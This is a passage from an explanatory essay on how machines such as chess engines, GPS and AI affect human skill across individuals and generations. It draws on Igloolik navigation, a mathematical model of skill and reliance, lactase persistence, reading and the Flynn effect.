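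Soviet life changed in many other ways around 1989, so the timing alone isn't conclusive. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore looked for more specific signs of computer training. Early chess computers always opened the same way when playing White, so people usually took White themselves. Western players' moves improved more in their White games than in their Black ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time improved. A general difference between the regions wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

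The computers seem to have helped by providing opponents, since players in countries with fewer chess events gained more from them. A chess computer also replies only after the player has chosen a move, so the player still has to think. Like a guided tutor, it adds to a person's practice, whereas the open chatbot in Turkey let students skip theirs.

Players who could practise against computers were worse at turning an opponent's blunder into a win, probably because computers don't make the lapses of concentration that players need to learn to exploit. They also entered fewer tournaments, where they would have met more human mistakes. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* recommends combining AI training with human partners.

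### Can people pass on what a machine discovers?

A machine can change how a whole community plays even if few people learn from it directly. Once a professional starts winning with a technique found by a program, rivals can copy it from published games and coaches can teach it to children. Human inventions spread by the same horizontal and oblique routes. Payoff-biased learning also helps. Research on Go cited in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* found that players' choice of opening move depended strongly on how well it had worked for others.

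But a technique could disappear once people have only each other to learn from. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues tested this in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) with 177 people who solved puzzles in chains of eight. Each puzzle was a map of six points joined by arrows, and following an arrow brought a gain or a loss. Players watched the previous player's solution, then had 15 seconds to choose eight moves that would earn as much as possible.

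People tend to avoid routes that begin with a big loss, even when a larger gain follows. In half of the 1,600 chains, the second player was an algorithm designed to explore those routes. The next person did better than they otherwise would have, but the benefit quickly vanished further down the chain. People copied solutions less faithfully when the solutions went against their dislike of losses.

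*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a different result. The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were programs trained on the puzzles. The other 1,155 players in the experiment were people. In these puzzles, accepting three losses of 50 points gave access to moves worth 400 each. The best possible score was 2,650 points, compared with 2,000 for someone who always took the largest immediate gain.

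From the second generation on, participants saw the average scores of five earlier players and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program. They then watched and repeated that player's solutions to four puzzles, and tried each puzzle themselves.

In the populations without programs, only one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with programs, people learned the strategy from the programs, and nine of these populations kept it until the end. By then, three generations had learned only from people.

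"Kept" is fairly generous, since it required only the top scorer in each generation to use the strategy. The benefit may also have been fading. Players in populations that started with programs scored about 405 points more than the others in the first generation after the programs and 229 more in the last, though both estimates are imprecise.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results. In the first, the researchers tuned the algorithm to score about as well as a person, and participants couldn't choose whom to copy. In the second, the programs were clearly better, and 87% of participants chose the highest scorer available. Participants in the second experiment also watched and repeated four solutions by the same player, which may have made the general rule easier to learn.

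Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can change human culture if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes pilot experiments that failed to meet these conditions. Some strategies were so simple that people found them without help. Others required long, exact sequences of moves that people couldn't learn or pass on. In the team's computer simulations of populations, the machines' discoveries stopped helping if learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer.

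When people can't learn what a machine has discovered, they may just rely on the machine. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist. AlphaGo gave Go players new intuitions about the game, but so far AlphaFold has not done the same for scientists who study proteins.

The experiment supports the idea that people can preserve a machine's discovery without the machine, but on a very small scale. Participants typically spent 14 minutes on the whole study, and the strategy, accepting some losses early on, can be stated in one sentence. Professional Go and medical diagnosis take far longer to learn, and skills like these may be much easier to lose between generations.

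### More uniform play

If players all learn from the same few programs, they may start to play alike, even if their moves are new to the game. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty, which is how a piece of work compares with what came before, from diversity, which is how much a group's work varies. The rise in novelty after AlphaGo is therefore not evidence that Go became more varied.

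The variety of Go openings began to fall long before AlphaGo. Beheim (2025) studied four centuries of openings in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Youngblood and colleagues summarise the findings: variety peaked in the early 1980s, then declined as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. Beheim also found that programs that taught themselves without human games arrived at many of the openings people already used. Some of the similarity between people's and programs' openings may therefore be because both found good moves.

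Some of the evidence that chess play has become more uniform is opinion. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style between players. Competition counteracts this to some extent, because opponents have usually prepared for the popular openings, which gives players a reason to choose others. Most jobs don't have this pressure; two accountants who use the same chatbot, for example, lose nothing by writing identical reports.

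### What made these games favourable

The ban on computer help in competition is probably the biggest difference between these games and ordinary work. A player who wants to win tournaments still needs to be good at the game, however good the programs become. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same people in conventional chess and in tournaments that allowed engines. They conclude that adopting AI makes players' traditional competitive abilities obsolete. Most jobs are more like the engine tournaments, because employers pay for results and usually don't mind if AI helped.

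Feedback is also unusually good in chess and Go. A player can run a lost game through an engine and see within seconds where it went wrong and what would have been better. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma may not find out for years, and a manager may never learn whether a different decision would have been better. Programmers are somewhere in between, because a test can show at once that their code runs but not whether anyone will be able to maintain it.

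Players also want the skill itself. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee said the program had made him realise he needed to study Go more. Having a program choose all the moves would defeat the purpose of playing, whereas a student with an essay due tomorrow or an employee with a report to file often just wants the finished document.

Finally, results and games are public, so players can look up who is winning, replay their games move by move, and see what to copy. By contrast, most office work stays inside the firm, and readers can't tell from a good report how much of it AI wrote.

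A ban alone isn't enough, because it doesn't control how people practise. The closed-book exams in China kept AI out too, but students who seemed to be outsourcing their homework did worse in them. Professional players are also unusually motivated. Chess and Go had all of these advantages at once, so we can't tell from them which ones people need in order to improve.

Employers could reproduce some of these conditions. A firm could schedule regular work without AI, as airlines do with simulator checks, and let junior staff see how the best people handled the same task. Exact feedback would be harder to provide, because in many jobs neither the staff nor the AI can determine for certain what the best decision would have been.

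## Inuit hunters and satellite navigation: a skill across generations

Inuit hunters, unlike chess and Go players in competition, are free to use a machine. A hunter getting home through fog has good reason to use a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver, and many hunters in Igloolik, a settlement on a small island in the Canadian Arctic, started using them around 2000. The community at the time included elders who could cross the sea ice without instruments and young people who could not.

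*Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005), published in Current Anthropology with comments from other scholars, is the main account. An earlier version, with long extracts from interviews, is a chapter of the anthropologist Claudio Aporta's thesis, *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003). Aporta interviewed hunters and travelled with them but did not test how well people of different ages could navigate, so the evidence that the skill declined is mostly what hunters and elders said.

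### Finding the way without instruments

The land around Igloolik is low, with few landmarks, and ice covers the sea for much of the year. A magnetic compass works badly so close to the magnetic pole. Hunters found their way mainly by the wind, and their language, Inuktitut, has terms for 16 bearings based on four named winds. Because the wind can shift without a traveller noticing, they also checked the snow. The prevailing wind, Uangnaq, shapes a type of drift that points west-northwest, which shows travellers their direction even when another wind is blowing. Hunters also used stars, tides, currents and the behaviour of animals, and had memorised hundreds of place names, according to Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*

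These methods could be very accurate. In February 2001, a hunter travelling with Aporta had to leave a sled on one of the flattest parts of the mainland. Two days later, the hunter led the group back using the snowdrifts and the only visible hill. When they stopped to check Aporta's receiver, the sled was 0.9 kilometres away. Without the receiver, the hunter would have searched in circles until the sled turned up.

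Boys learned to navigate outside the classroom, by travelling with experienced relatives who asked them during tea breaks where various places were. Dog teams were slow and quiet, so people could also teach on the move. Elders giving directions described each bay, point and cairn the traveller would pass. This is close to Sterelny's picture of apprentices who learn while adults do their ordinary work.

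### Why hunters wanted GPS

The first GPS receivers reached Igloolik in the mid-1990s. By 1998 about 40 hunters owned one, but only 20 to 30 were using theirs or learning to. Several of the receivers had come free with an all-terrain vehicle. Users of the early models had to understand coordinates, which most hunters found too abstract. Until May 2000, the United States also deliberately added errors to the signal that could put a position off by several hundred metres. After that, receivers costing less than $500 became very accurate. Newer ones displayed a map, and soon most people in the settlement had one or could borrow one from a relative.

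GPS was most useful in fog, which can hide every natural clue. Herve Paniaq, a respected elder, used to wait for it to lift, but said people with a receiver could now keep going. GPS also helped on summer walrus hunts, when boats go far out among floating ice, beyond sight of land. Hunters must carry enough fuel to get home while leaving room for the walrus, and can waste several gallons correcting their course. A receiver lets them go straight back to camp.

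Experienced hunters often used GPS only for the last part of a journey. During one blizzard, an elder, Lukie Airut, led a group back towards a cabin by traditional methods, although a companion had the cabin's position stored on a GPS receiver. Airut asked for the receiver only when they reached the lake where the cabin stood, and it saved them from searching the shore.

GPS reduced the risk of less experienced travellers getting lost and made it easier for them to take part in hunting. Without accident rates from before and after GPS arrived, it is harder to say whether it made travel safer overall.

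### When the receiver isn't enough

Receivers work poorly in extreme cold. Hunters had to keep them under several layers of clothing to protect the batteries, and in winter the screen could freeze within seconds of being exposed to the air. At a meeting in March 2001, elders admired the technology but worried that young people would depend on something that could break.

They also worried about GPS receivers that work properly, because a basic receiver gives the direction of a destination but not the condition of the ice in between. Louis Alianakuluk, one of the elders, described a search for an overdue traveller during a blizzard. The leader was following a GPS receiver straight towards the chosen search area. Alianakuluk realised that this would take the group into a field of pressure ridges, where the ice has buckled into rough walls, and possibly to the edge of the solid ice. He took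 over, steered by the snowdrifts and brought everyone to the right place by a safer route.

Someone who had learned only to follow the GPS arrow would not have known to turn. The group in the blizzard was safe because one member had learned to travel before GPS existed. The automated plants Bainbridge described similarly relied on operators who had once run them by hand.

### What interrupted the teaching

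GPS can't have started the decline. People in Igloolik were already worried about young hunters' dependence on machines in the mid-1990s, when the first receivers were just appearing. Aporta also met a 17-year-old who had spent an afternoon failing to find a broken snowmobile from directions that used place names and winds, which his father had apparently expected to be enough. The boy had spent most of his childhood in a community without GPS and still hadn't learned the older methods well enough to follow the directions.

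The earlier changes are more likely causes. Families in the region began moving into permanent settlements in 1959, under government programmes. Children born there spent much of their time at school instead of travelling with their parents, and adults with paid jobs had to fit hunting into weekends. Snowmobiles made the trips faster and noisier, which left less chance to teach on the way. Theo Ikummaq, a hunter Aporta interviewed in 2000, said some people of the same age relied on GPS "because their fathers didn't sit down with them" or take them out on the land.

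This is niche construction in the broad sense. Houses, a school and a working week became part of the environment that children inherited, and they no longer learned to navigate as part of growing up. The result for the young was never-skilling, whereas the older hunters in these stories don't seem to have lost much skill after getting GPS.

Aporta and Higgs see GPS as a solution to problems that the other changes had created. Someone who can hunt only on Saturdays, for example, needs a way to travel whatever the weather is that day. But GPS may also have made the loss harder to reverse. Before it arrived, a young person who couldn't navigate had to learn, travel with somebody who could, or stay at home. With a receiver they could go anyway, so they had less reason to ask an elder.

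Aporta and Higgs draw on the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who argued that modern devices deliver a result while hiding the work behind it, as an automatic coffee machine does. A hunter with GPS can still pay close attention to the wind and snow, but no longer has to. Aporta and Higgs decline to judge how much the Inuit would lose if that attention disappeared.

### Keeping a record

Igloolik's elders and its research centre have recorded interviews about traditional knowledge since 1986. Aporta used GPS to map trails and place names. Aporta (2005) describes a CD-ROM, piloted in the local high school, that combined such maps with photographs of the horizon and recordings of people describing routes. The research centre also ran GPS courses designed to use young people's interest in the device to introduce the older methods. Nobody formally evaluated the courses, though Aporta saw signs that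 they increased interest in both GPS and the older methods.

These records can preserve the names of places and the routes between them after the last person who knew them has died. The records are less likely to preserve the ability to navigate by these names and routes in a blizzard, which takes years of practice.

### GPS and spatial memory

The history of Igloolik can't show what GPS does to an individual's abilities, because too much else changed. Dahmani and Bohbot studied this in 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35 (*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, 2020). They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the drivers in two virtual mazes.

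In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which of each pair held an object. The researchers then changed the pairs. This would cause mistakes for someone who had only learned to go left on seeing the pyramids, but not for someone who knew where the correct path lay among the landmarks.

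Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial with new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). They also drew poorer maps of the other maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks there (−0.26), though they learned both mazes just as quickly. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. The study reports 33 correlations between GPS habits and navigation in this first round of tests. Nine were statistically significant, and all nine linked GPS habits to worse navigation.

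About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back for an unplanned second test. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (a correlation of −0.52) and on the second trial with new pairs (−0.68). These correlations are large but very imprecise, because they come from only 13 people.

Dahmani and Bohbot think that GPS probably caused the decline, because people who used it more did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. If they had turned to GPS because they were bad at navigation, they would presumably have known it. But the ratings were a poor guide to performance. They were unrelated to results in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly made more mistakes after the pairs changed. Some weak navigators could therefore have relied on GPS without considering themselves weak. The researchers also caution against drawing strong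 conclusions from such a small follow-up.

A later meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), combined 18 studies. GPS use had a small negative correlation with how well people knew an environment (−0.18) and with how they rated their own sense of direction (−0.25). It had no clear relationship with how well they found their way (0.07, confidence interval −0.28 to 0.41). Most of the experiments on finding the way tested people while they were using GPS, so that last result is limited evidence about how well they navigate without it.

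Miola and colleagues rated about 69% of the studies they reviewed as having a moderate or high risk of bias, and they think causation may run both ways. In one experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect, people navigated with GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week over three months, with no significant effect on their ability to find their way. But that study had a high risk of bias, and three months is short compared with years of daily use. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) also found no link between relying on GPS and navigating badly.

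People probably learn less about a place when GPS guides them through it. The evidence that GPS weakens their general ability to navigate is much less convincing.

### Krakauer's model of skill and reliance

Krakauer, who described pilots' dependence on automation, has also built a mathematical model of how a tool and a person's skill affect each other.

The model tracks a person's unaided skill, s, and their reliance, x, which is the share of steps in a task that they hand to the tool. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

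r(1 − x)(τ − s) − μxs

The first part is learning. People learn from the steps they do themselves, 1 − x, and learn more slowly as they approach a ceiling, τ. The second part is loss, which increases with the share of steps they offload. The constants r and μ set the speed of learning and loss. Reliance changes at the rate

βaT(1 − x) − [α(1 − a) + ε]x

Here a is the tool's availability, from 0 to 1, and T is the temptation to use it. Temptation falls sharply around a skill of 0.5, from about 0.97 at a skill of 0.2 to about 0.03 at a skill of 0.8. The second part describes people giving up the tool, which they do faster when it is less available. The constants β, α and ε set how quickly people adopt and abandon it.

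The two equations form a loop in which people with less skill offload more, practice less and so lose more skill. At an availability of 0.6, someone who starts out skilled can settle at a skill of 0.99 and offload about 1% of steps, while someone who starts with no skill settles at 0.19 and offloads nearly 80%. This is called bistability, which means that the same conditions have two stable outcomes, and which one a person reaches depends on their history. Krakauer argues that whole populations can get stuck in a similar way.

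With the values that Krakauer chose for the constants, the outcomes are as follows:

| Availability of the tool | Someone who never learned | Someone well trained |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.38 | Becomes skilled | Stays skilled |
| About 0.38 to 0.87 | Becomes dependent | Stays skilled |
| Above about 0.87 | Becomes dependent | Loses the skill |

The model also has hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change doesn't by itself undo its effect. If availability rises above 0.87 and an expert loses the skill, the skill won't come back unless availability falls below about 0.38.

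These thresholds depend on the constants. They would rise to about 0.56 and 0.97 if skill faded half as fast, and fall to about 0.23 and 0.72 if it faded twice as fast. Nobody has measured availability on this scale for a real tool, so the thresholds can't be read as measurements of how much access to AI or GPS is safe.

### Why a map and a GPS device differ

Krakauer calls the ceiling τ the tool's transparency, meaning how much of the tool's working a user can reproduce mentally. A map shows where places are in relation to each other, and planning a route on paper is good practice for planning one in your head. A GPS device works out the route without showing the user how, then gives instructions, so someone could follow them for years without learning how to choose a route.

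Krakauer estimates the transparency of a map at 0.93 and that of a GPS device at 0.25. In the model, transparency limits how skilled a user can become, and 0.25 is far below the skill level at which the temptation to use the device drops. All GPS users therefore end up dependent, including those who started as experts. Krakauer suggests that AI has a similar effect when people accept its answers uncritically, but that it can build skill when they reconstruct and check its output.

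The thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 assume a perfectly transparent tool. With a ceiling of 0.93, the figure for a map, the upper threshold falls to about 0.71. Transparency helps in the model, but even an expert would therefore lose the skill with near-constant access to a map.

The prediction that GPS lowers even experts' skill depends on the questionable assumption that the tool's transparency limits its users' skill from the start. Krakauer models only people who learn through the tool, so an expert who picks up a GPS device begins at 0.25 at most, whatever they could do before. The equations hold their skill at 0.25 even if the device is never available. Real hunters can practise by reading the snow, which doesn't depend on how a receiver works. Airut could travel with someone who had GPS and still lead the way through a blizzard.

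### Data and predictions

Parts of the model are well supported. Skills fade without practice, and experiments show that people offload more when they have recently offloaded another task. But the claim that these processes combine to produce two stable states is mostly a prediction. Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for it is only correlational and that nobody has measured skill and reliance together as the model requires.

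Krakauer rates the evidence that the thresholds depend on earlier learning as strong, which seems too generous. Part of that evidence is the follow-up of 13 Montreal drivers. Another part concerns airline pilots who depend on automation. Krakauer uses them to illustrate what happens to people with little prior learning, but airline pilots are highly trained.

The evidence on maps and GPS is also mixed. Krakauer cites a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked through a real environment with GPS, with a map, or after a guide had shown them the route. The GPS group travelled further and stopped more often than the map group. But in their review, Miola and colleagues say the GPS group knew the routes less well than the guided group, not the map group. Of two later experiments in the review, one found that map users learned the layout better than GPS users, and the other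 found no difference in how well they could judge directions. All three experiments measured what people learned about particular places, not whether years of using maps makes someone a better navigator than years of using GPS.

Two experiments could test the model more directly. Researchers could make a tool more available to a group until their unaided skill fell, then make it less available and see whether the skill returned at the same level of availability or only at a much lower one. They could also teach two groups the same material with the same tool, introducing the tool before basic training for one group and after it for the other. If the model is right, the groups will end up with very different levels of unaided skill, and the gap will persist even if they later use the tool equally.

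Igloolik fits the second prediction, since people who had learned to navigate before GPS used it sparingly, while those who had not learned by then relied on it more. But the older hunters had also spent far more time on the land, which could explain the difference without any tipping point. The model also leaves out teachers. In its equations, a dependent person recovers through practice alone once the tool becomes scarce enough. A young hunter who put away the GPS receiver would also need to travel with someone who still knew the ice.

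## Milk digestion, reading and test scores: how fast a population can change

Navigation skills in Igloolik declined within a few decades, much too fast for genetic change to explain. But when people alter their surroundings for long enough, the population's genes can change too. An altered environment can affect later generations in three ways. Natural selection may favour different genes, children may learn different things from other people, and their bodies and minds may develop differently because of what they eat, see and do. Adult milk digestion is the best-researched human case of this kind of selection, and reading is a clear case of learning from others. The rise and fall of intelligence-test scores probably involves both learning and development.

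### Milk digestion

Babies digest lactose, the main sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. About 65% of people make very little lactase after weaning, according to *The Importance of Lactose in the Human Diet*. If they drink milk, bacteria in the bowel ferment the undigested lactose, which often causes pain, bloating and diarrhoea. Other people keep making lactase as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. In Europe, this trait comes mainly from a single gene variant.

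Europeans used milk long before most of them could digest it as adults. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed and colleagues (2022) drew on about 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 archaeological sites. They found that milk use has been widespread since the Neolithic, when farming reached Europe. Yet the gene variant that lets adults digest milk was very rare or absent among early Neolithic people in central Europe, according to DNA studies cited by Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 71 to 80% of people in Germany and Austria today have at least one copy.

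Famine and disease may explain the spread of the milk-digestion variant better than milk's value as a food does. If people who could digest milk had more surviving children simply because it was a valuable food, selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk. Evershed and colleagues found that the extent of milk use explained the variant's spread less well than settlement density, the use of wild animals and swings in population, three measures they treat as signs of famine and disease. They propose that people without the variant drank milk anyway, though it could give them diarrhoea, which is usually a nuisance but can kill someone who is already starving or ill. In a famine, people without the variant would have been more likely to die before or during their reproductive years (University of Exeter, 2022).

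The evidence is indirect, since nobody can measure how many infections a Neolithic village had. If the explanation is right, though, dairying alone didn't determine how strongly selection acted, because drinking milk could be almost harmless for generations and then deadly in a bad year.

### How long selection takes

*The Importance of Lactose in the Human Diet* cites a calculation that lactase persistence raised the share of people surviving to reproductive age by 5 to 10% in each generation. That makes it one of the most strongly selected human traits of the past 10,000 years. Even selection this strong takes a long time to change a population.

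Suppose a variant has a 5% advantage and makes up 1% of all copies of its gene, so that there is one copy of the variant for every 99 of the ordinary version. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05. The two versions are equally common after t generations, where 1.05 to the power t equals 99. This gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. At 27 years per generation, that is roughly 2,500 years:

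| Generations | Years | Share of gene copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 108 | 1.2% |
| 25 | 675 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,350 | 10.4% |
| 75 | 2,025 | 28.2% |
| 94 | 2,538 | 49.8% |

This calculation is simpler than the real case. Lactase persistence is dominant, so one copy of the variant is enough to digest milk. Once the variant is common, many people have two copies, and the second gives no further advantage. If everyone with at least one copy has the 5% advantage, the variant takes about 115 generations to reach 50%, though by then three-quarters of people can digest milk. The advantage probably also varied a lot between good years and famines. Neither complication much changes the result for the first century, when a rare variant with a strong advantage would still be rare.

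### When the environment outlasts the behaviour

Some changes to the environment build up over many generations. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) describes how Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa cut clearings in the rainforest to grow yams. The clearings left more standing water, where malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred. This strengthened selection for a gene variant that protects people with one copy against malaria but causes sickle-cell disease in people with two. The strength of this selection depends on the amount of standing water, which depends on rainfall and past clearing as well as on how many people grow yams today.

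Their mathematical model therefore puts a resource, such as standing water, between people's behaviour and their genes. In each generation, a share x of the population has a cultural trait that adds to the resource. In the simplest version, the amount of the resource, R, is the average of x over the last n generations:

R = (x in this generation + x in each of the n − 1 generations before it) / n

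In one standard setup of the model, selection favours one version of a gene when R is above 0.5 and the other when it is below.

Suppose n is 10 and everyone takes up the practice at once. R reaches 0.5 after five generations, so selection doesn't start to favour the new version of the gene until the sixth. If everyone abandons the practice many centuries later, R stays above 0.5 for another four generations, and selection keeps favouring the new version during that time even though people have stopped the practice.

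These delays are typically shorter than those in the same researchers' purely genetic model in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999), because a cultural trait can spread through a population faster than a gene. According to the later review by Laland and colleagues, similar models can also produce momentum, where a population keeps evolving in the same direction after selection has changed.

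The 2001 model also shows that a practice can spread even if it leaves people with fewer descendants. In one example, natural selection favours people with a trait by about a fifth over people without it, but the trait still dies out because of children's preferences about what to learn. When only one parent has the trait, just a quarter of the children adopt it.

These results concern genes in an imaginary population. By analogy, a skill that depends on trained teachers, textbooks and exams built up over many years could also decline only after a delay. Children might go on learning to write well for some time after most adults started leaving their writing to AI. A later return to unaided writing would also have to wait for new teachers. The model doesn't cover teaching, so we can't use it to estimate how long either delay would last.

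### Reading and the brain

People began to write only 5,000 to 6,000 years ago. A strongly favoured gene variant can become common in half that time, so the date alone doesn't rule out genes for reading. But until recently most people couldn't read, so natural selection had little chance to favour good readers. Adults who never went to school can also learn to read.

Learning to read changes the brain considerably. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten couldn't read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Including people who learned as adults let the researchers separate the effect of reading from the other effects of schooling, which most earlier studies couldn't do because they compared only people who had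 been to school with people who hadn't.

In better readers, a small area on the underside of the brain's left half responded more strongly to strings of letters. Written sentences also activated almost the whole left-sided network that handles spoken language. In an area that processes speech sounds, hearing speech produced roughly twice as much activity in people who read well as in those who couldn't read. Nearly all of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

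Reading may have a small drawback. In the brain area that responds to letters, the response to faces was weaker in readers, especially those who had learned as children. The strongest responses to faces, in nearby areas, were unchanged. Dehaene and colleagues wondered whether reading makes people worse at recognising faces, but they didn't test it. As with the brain recordings of ChatGPT users, a difference in activity doesn't show that anyone has lost an ability.

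The study scanned each person only once, and the groups differed in more than reading. For example, some brain responses to faces and houses seemed to depend on whether people lived in a city or the countryside. Even so, the differences in how people responded to writing are hard to explain by anything other than learning to read.

Reading has therefore spread to more than 80% of the world's population without a gene for it, but each generation has to learn it from scratch. Never-skilling could happen to a whole country within about 20 years. If the country stopped teaching children to read, its next generation of young adults could be largely illiterate, despite having the same genes as their literate parents.

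### Are some ways of thinking learned too?

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that several abilities usually considered part of human nature are learned from other people, as reading is. These include language, imitation and "mindreading" (working out what other people think and feel). Heyes calls them cognitive gadgets. In her view, genes make children sociable, attentive to faces and voices, and good at learning in general. Children then build the gadgets through conversation, games and teaching.

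Some of the evidence comes from two groups of deaf people in Nicaragua who learned a new sign language about ten years apart. The older group learned it when the language had very few words for thoughts and beliefs, and the younger group learned it after the language had gained more. People in the older group were less likely to pass a test of whether they understood that someone else could hold a false belief. They had spent ten more years observing other people, but this hadn't made up for the lack of conversation about what people think.

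If Heyes is right, culture could change how people think within a few generations, and people could also lose some mental abilities. Heyes describes human minds as "more agile, but also more fragile" than researchers had thought. Wars and epidemics could destroy both know-how and the means of acquiring it.

But Heyes also gives reasons to think that people pass on the gadgets reliably. Children learn them repeatedly from parents, other adults and friends. Researchers haven't measured how much disruption this learning could withstand. Adults who delegate reports to AI at work are unlikely to disrupt it much, but a large fall in how much adults talk with young children would be a more serious threat.

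Some critics think Heyes's theory dismisses the evidence for inborn abilities too quickly. Others point out that literacy didn't spread by literate groups outcompeting illiterate ones, which is how Heyes thinks the other gadgets spread. People may also have first learned these abilities from each other, with genes later evolving to make the learning easier. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes replies that embracing this idea would leave research on the origins of human thinking too loosely constrained by evidence. That is a fair point about how to do research, but it doesn't show that genes played no such part.

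In *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, the philosopher Rachael Brown accepts for the sake of argument that the gadgets exist but doubts that they could improve quickly. A bow maker can see how a bow works, and can try a different wood or copy a neighbour's better design many times in a lifetime. But a mental mechanism is hidden in the brain and forms largely in early childhood, so people can't easily tell which change in upbringing would improve it. Brown concludes that gadgets would evolve more like limbs than tools, and that rapid changes in them would probably not be improvements.

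This objection makes it less likely that human minds would quickly adapt to AI in useful ways. It doesn't make losses less likely, because accidental changes are more likely to damage a complicated mechanism than to improve it. The risk may be smaller for basic cognitive capacities. Heyes puts working memory partly in the genetic starter kit, although upbringing and culture also develop it.

### Norwegian brothers and the Flynn effect

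Intelligence tests are the closest thing to a long record of basic capacities in whole populations. Average scores rose by about three points a decade over the past century, according to two meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. The scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. More recently, scores have fallen in several countries. In Norway, where the armed forces test young men, scores rose until the mid-1990s and then began to fall.

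Some researchers blamed the falls in scores on changes in who was having children. They argued that people with lower scores have more children and pass on their genes. Immigration could also change the average without anyone's upbringing getting worse.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested these explanations in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) by comparing the scores of Norwegian brothers born between 1962 and 1991. Suppose sons average 110 in one kind of family and 90 in another. If half of all boys come from each kind, the overall average is 100. If the lower-scoring families come to have 70% of the boys, it falls to 96. But younger brothers still score the same as older ones, so a comparison within families would show no decline.

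The comparison of brothers reproduced the rise, the turning point and the fall. Brothers differ genetically, but each gets a random half of the same two parents' genes, so there is no reason for the later-born to inherit worse ones. Firstborn children do tend to score slightly higher, but a constant effect of birth order couldn't make younger brothers gain on older ones in one period and fall behind in another. Something in the environment must have changed between the brothers' births or as they grew up.

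This is strong evidence that changes in the mix of families didn't cause the fall. The idea that men with lower scores have more children is also contradicted by Swedish evidence. Among men born in Sweden from 1951 to 1967, those with higher conscription scores had more children, according to research cited in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*. But comparing brothers can't identify which part of the environment mattered, because schooling, nutrition, leisure and technology all changed over those three decades.

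Comparing brothers also can't show whether the men's abilities changed or only their results on this test. The Norwegian fall was in arithmetic and vocabulary. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes one explanation, which is that young men increasingly relied on digital tools for calculation and that the vocabulary questions had become outdated. A test from the 1950s might ask what a "wireless" is, and a young person today could give a sensible answer that is wrong according to the scoring key. Questions like this could lower a younger brother's score even if he were as able as his older brother.

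A more recent study of Norwegian conscripts, covered in the same review, suggests that changes in how the test works and in what people specialise in may explain the trend better than changes in intelligence. The rise in scores may not reflect a general change in intelligence either. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* summarises research in which abstract reasoning improved while rote calculation and visual-spatial ability declined. People may have become better at the kinds of thinking they practised and worse at others.

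AI chatbots can't have caused the fall in arithmetic, because even the youngest of these men were adults before ChatGPT existed. If calculators caused it, it would be a case of never-skilling in one subject, and basic capacities might not have changed. But changes in how the men grew up may have affected basic capacities too, which is a reason for some caution about the brain-training argument that offloading won't affect them.

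### Could AI change human genes?

A person who lets AI do their reasoning doesn't pass on weaker genes for reasoning as a result. Genes become more or less common when the people who carry them have more or fewer surviving children, or by chance. For AI to cause a genetic decline in some ability through natural selection, it would have to cause people with less of that ability to have more surviving children than people with more of it, over many generations.

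*How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), by the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks, examines how AI might affect natural selection by altering people's physical, biological and social environments, as Brooks describes in a popular account on PsyPost. According to SciTechDaily, he expects the genetic effects to be small compared with AI's immediate effects on people's lives and its effects on culture, and he stresses how hard such predictions are. This conclusion is much more modest than the headline, which mentions smaller brains and fewer friends.

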